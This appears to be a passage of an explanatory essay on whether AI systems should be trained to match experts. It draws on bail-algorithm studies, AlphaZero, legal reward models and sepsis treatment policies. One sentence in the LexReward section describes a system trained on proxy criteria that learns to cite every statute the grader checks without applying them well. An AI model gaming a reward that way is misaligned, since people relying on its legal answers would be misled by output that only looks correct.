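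When a doctor and a system disagree, their overall accuracy is a poor guide to who is right, because disagreements are likely to be more common in difficult cases, where both may be less accurate than usual. How often each has been right in similar disagreements is a better guide, but that record is hard to obtain. A later test may show who was right about a diagnosis, but there is no such test for a sepsis dose.

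Festor and colleagues call a related problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system might improve outcomes on average but occasionally give bad advice, without explaining enough for doctors to tell which unusual recommendations to follow. Their simulation avoided this problem because they had designed the extreme doses to be unsafe.

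## Should the gap be closed, and how?

Training a system to agree with experts would remove its unusual recommendations, including any that were better than the experts' own. Research on bail in the United States gives some idea of how much could be lost, because courts keep records of what defendants did after judges released them.

### Bail judges and algorithms

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, and compared its choices with those of judges. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. An algorithm that copied the judges would not have achieved these gains.

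Such figures are hard to verify because researchers can see how defendants behave on release only if a judge releases them. If an algorithm would free someone whom a judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have come back to court. This is an example of the selective-labels problem, in which the decision-makers being evaluated also determine which outcomes researchers can see.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Rambachan later did. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers can count those ten as jailed. If court records show that the remaining 80 committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing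 whom to jail. This method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail.

Those judges had worked without the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's advice and could override it. The algorithm added up points for facts such as a defendant's age and previous arrests, and recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

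The researchers measured the effect of each judge's overrides as

misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate among people the algorithm would have released,

where misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again, and the algorithm releases the same share of defendants as the judge. Without that condition, a judge could look skilled simply by jailing more people. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest, but prefers to jail more or fewer of them, gets a result of zero.

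The second rate includes some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate it. For all defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of those released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. Many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the line for these groups did not have to extend far.

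On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than under the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. When the researchers replaced most of the extrapolation with worst-case and best-case limits, at least 87% still did worse.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but this is much less certain. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The extended line puts the rate for all defendants, jailed or not, at 14.7%. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would mean the judges were jailing the safer people. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point. If the true figure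 were 16.7%, about 21% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, and the judges would have been jailing the riskier people.

The judges who beat the algorithm were probably not just lucky, because a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for apparently similar defendants, but seemed to make better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

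### Goals that the algorithm omits

The weaker judges do not seem to look unskilled merely because they pursue goals the algorithm ignores. A judge who cares mainly about violence might accept more missed court dates, and would then look unskilled on a measure that counts both equally. But Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. The weaker judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly found that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime and racial disparities at the same time.

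In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might still consider a defendant's job or children, and would then be failing at the legal task, though not necessarily predicting badly. In sentencing, the law lets judges weigh several goals, so a comparison based on only one of them would be unfair.

Judges may have some goals that nobody would want a system to learn. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to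 40% in marginal cases. One possible reason is that judges who follow a recommendation are blamed less if the defendant commits a crime. A system trained on such decisions could learn to protect judges from criticism.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to algorithms. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw whether a risk assessment recommended cash bail or release on a signature. Seeing the recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Following the risk assessment every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did.

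Random assignment can also get around the problem of selective labels. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two groups, and 600 in the first group and 630 in the second are released on a signature and stay out of trouble. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge must therefore have imposed about 30 fewer unnecessary cash bails in the second group, even though nobody knows the total in either. The trial never used the risk assessment alone to make decisions, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits when comparing it with the judge.

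The two studies may not conflict. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, which tests how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as given, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them, which a developer could correct by raising the threshold. But the studies covered different places, risk scores and decisions, so the Dane County algorithm may have been worse, or the judge there better.

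### Experts who learned from AlphaZero

If a system is better than the experts, they can close the gap by learning from it. AlphaZero is a chess program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human examples. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program's internal calculations for patterns that represent chess concepts. They kept only concepts that another AI system could learn and that contained information not found in human games.

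Schut and colleagues then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such positions before and after studying AlphaZero's solutions, and all four improved. With only four players, some of the improvement may have been chance or practice, and the researchers call the study preliminary. It still suggests that even the best experts can learn from a system's unusual choices. The grandmasters would probably have learned less from a program trained to play like them.

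Some of what makes a system strong may be harder to pass on. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers of calculation. Accuracy was only 50% to 65% for the deeper layers, which contribute more to the program's strength. The deeper layers may use ideas that people don't have, or may store familiar ideas in a form the test couldn't detect.

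Chess players have good reason to study AlphaZero's odd moves because they know it wins, but doctors have no comparable reason to adopt the odd doses recommended by a sepsis policy that nobody has tested in a trial.

### Rewards based on experts' criteria

When expert recommendations are right, developers can bring a system closer to them in several ways. They can replace the proxy, as with the hospital score that predicted illness instead of cost, or PPAPlace's use of predicted timing. They can also have models review one another's work. More directly, they can reward a system during training for meeting criteria that experts have written.

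Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese law in *LexReward*. Legal experts listed what a good answer needs and compared models' answers with reference answers to find what was missing. The resulting criteria cover writing style, legal content and reasoning. For content, a language model scores how an answer treats the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision, each from 0 to 1, and then averages the four scores.

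Such scores often tie, which gives a system no basis for ranking one answer above another. The researchers therefore used the scores to build pairs of better and worse answers, and trained reward models on the pairs. They tested the content model by having it choose among five language models' answers to a set of legal tasks. The five models scored 49.6 on average. Choosing by the experts' criteria raised the score to 60.3, and choosing with the content model raised it to 66.3.

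However, a general reward model that had not learned from these criteria reached 68.0. The criteria were useful, but they did not give the specialised model an advantage in this test. They are also proxies, so a system trained heavily on them may learn to mention every statute the grader looks for without applying any of those statutes well.

Cai and colleagues kept the three qualities separate by training a reward model for each. This makes faults easier to find, because a single score of 0.7 could describe either sound law in clumsy prose or the reverse. A developer who trains one system on all three must still combine them. The researchers did this by starting from the original model and adding together the changes that each kind of training had made to it:

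merged model = original model + style changes + content changes + reasoning changes.

The three sets of changes overlapped very little, which suggested that they might not interfere with each other. The merged model nearly matched the specialised one on content, scoring 65.8 against 66.3. But its accuracy at picking the better-written text fell from 81.8% to 69.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The sum also used equal weights, though lawyers might reasonably care more about a wrong statute than an awkward sentence.

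### Penalties for straying from expert practice

Developers can also penalise a system for departing from what experts normally do. Cai and colleagues' reward for style works this way:

style reward = −(1/5) × Σ dₖ/sₖ.

Here dₖ is how far an answer is from typical court documents on one of five features, such as sentence length or the use of legal terms, and sₖ is the average of that distance for real court documents. If an answer's five ratios are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, its reward is −1.1. Real court documents average about −1, and a document that is typical on all five features gets the highest possible reward, 0. On its own, this reward picked the better-written text 79% of the time.

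One drawback is that an original, well-written judgment would receive a lower reward than a bland one. The reward also does not depend on whether the judgment states the law correctly.

For a system that chooses actions, a common version is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(system's policy, experts' practice).

A penalty can keep the system close to experts' practice, just as developers use one to keep a language model close to its original behaviour. Suppose doctors give a high dose 10% of the time and a low dose 90% of the time, and the system estimates that the high dose is worth 1 point more. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the system would choose the high dose 23% of the time, and with β = 0.25 it would choose it 86% of the time. It would never choose a treatment that doctors never give, however high the treatment's estimated value.

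Penalising a system for departing from what experts usually do could prevent mistakes like those of learned sepsis policies that recommended little or no treatment for very sick patients. But it would also prevent the system from discovering a good treatment that nobody uses, and it treats common practice as good practice. If Angelova and colleagues are right, penalising an algorithm for straying from the average bail judge would make it worse.

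### Imitation that allows for poor decisions

A system that learns from doctors' records can try to separate good decisions from bad ones. A simple approach is to copy the treatments given to patients who lived and avoid those given to patients who died, but a patient can survive a poor decision or die despite a good one. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead judge each decision separately.

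A rule based on clinical knowledge first flags doctors' decisions that had an immediate bad effect when a better option was evident. The program learns one policy from the flagged decisions and a second from the unflagged ones. The second policy is rewarded for resembling the unflagged decisions and penalised for resembling the flagged ones. The program then mixes the two into a third policy of intermediate quality, which for sepsis takes half its actions from each. Finally, it works out a reward function that reflects the differences in quality between the three policies, and uses it to train a final policy that can go beyond what the doctors did.

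Perera and colleagues tested the method on the records of 19,711 sepsis cases and 7,234 diabetes cases. Estimated deaths from sepsis were 19.6% lower than with the best competing method, and the estimated rate of high blood sugar in diabetes was 12.2% lower. No patient received the recommended treatment, so these estimates have the same weaknesses as earlier estimates for sepsis policies. The results also depend on the rule that flags bad decisions. That rule may flag the wrong ones, because a patient can get worse straight after the right treatment and a harmful dose can take days to do damage.

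### A range of options

A system can also show an expert every option that seems about as good as its top-ranked one, instead of giving only one recommendation in close calls like the AI Clinician's.

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on 21,189 intensive-care stays and repeatedly resampled the data to see how much each treatment's estimated value varied. Their system marks a treatment as rejected if it is significantly worse than the system's first choice, and as accepted if not. It also marks treatments that are missing from the records, so a doctor can tell a bad option from an untested one.

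The system rejected 69.9% of clinicians' actual decisions. When the researchers added rewards for short-term improvement, which is closer to what clinicians aim for, the figure fell only to 64.0%. Some of these rejections may have been over trivial differences, because a statistically significant difference between two treatments can be too small to matter to a patient. The researchers also seem to have applied the significance test to resampled estimates, which can make almost any difference look significant with enough resamples.

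Resampling shows how much an estimate depends on chance, but it cannot reveal a bias that affects every sample. Liu and colleagues found that their approach, like earlier sepsis policies, tended to undervalue aggressive treatment. They reduced this bias by taking more account of patients' condition and treatment when grouping them. Any remaining bias could make a narrow range of accepted options look much more reliable than it was.

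### Learning when to defer

Another approach is to leave the gap in place and decide, case by case, whether to follow the system or the expert. Suppose a system is right in 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, an expert is right in 85% of both, and 60% of cases are easy. The system alone would be right 81% of the time and the expert alone 85%. Using the system for easy cases and the expert for hard ones would be right 91% of the time (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 85%).

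The practical difficulty is finding the cases in which the system is better. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule for when a judge should follow the Dane County risk assessment. Because of selective labels, they could not calculate the assessment's exact error rate, so they assumed the worst rate consistent with the data. Under their rule, the judge follows the assessment only for groups of cases in which even this worst rate is lower than the judge's own.

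The rule they found left nearly all decisions to the judge. It followed the assessment only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were both relatively high and the assessment also included a violence warning. It reduced the worst-case error rate by only 0.004, or four cases in a thousand, compared with the judge alone. A cautious rule is unlikely to do harm but may have little benefit. This one also came from interim data on one county's decisions.

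A deferral rule could also depend on which expert is available. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that a court should let about a tenth of its judges override the algorithm freely and discourage the rest. But their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify that tenth, and neither experience nor a law degree predicted who was in it. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but that background would be a crude and unfair basis for deciding whom to trust.

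### Choosing an approach

The best approach depends partly on whether people can compare the outcomes of the system's choice and the expert's. Chip designers can take both layouts through the design process and keep the better one, so they have no reason to make a program imitate engineers. For sepsis doses, hospital records may not show whether closing the gap would help unless the doses were assigned in a trial or nearly at random.

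When outcomes are slow to appear or hard to observe, agreement among experts is often the best evidence available. If experts largely agree, it makes sense to train a system on their criteria or penalise it for departing from their practice. If they disagree, training towards the average would hide the disagreement, and it would be more honest for the system to present a range of options.

The case for closing the gap also depends on whether people can undo a mistake. A software project can risk trying a system's unusual suggestions because maintainers can usually reverse a bad change, but a doctor can't reverse a fatal dose.

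| Decision | Can people observe both outcomes? | Do experts agree? | Can people undo a mistake? | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layout | Yes, with design software | Less important, because results can settle it | Yes, before manufacture | Train on measured results |
| Software patch | Partly, with tests | Often, but not on small changes | Usually | Reward maintainers' criteria and keep human review |
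| Vasopressor dose | No | No | Often not | Show a range and run a trial |
| Bail | Only for people released | No | No | Let judges decide, and test their overrides |

Keeping a system close to expert practice is not always the cautious choice when mistakes are permanent. In Angelova and colleagues' study, bail judges with similar cases released between about 70% and 95% of defendants. The stricter judges therefore jailed some people whom other judges would have released, and an algorithm trained to match the stricter judges would jail more people like them.
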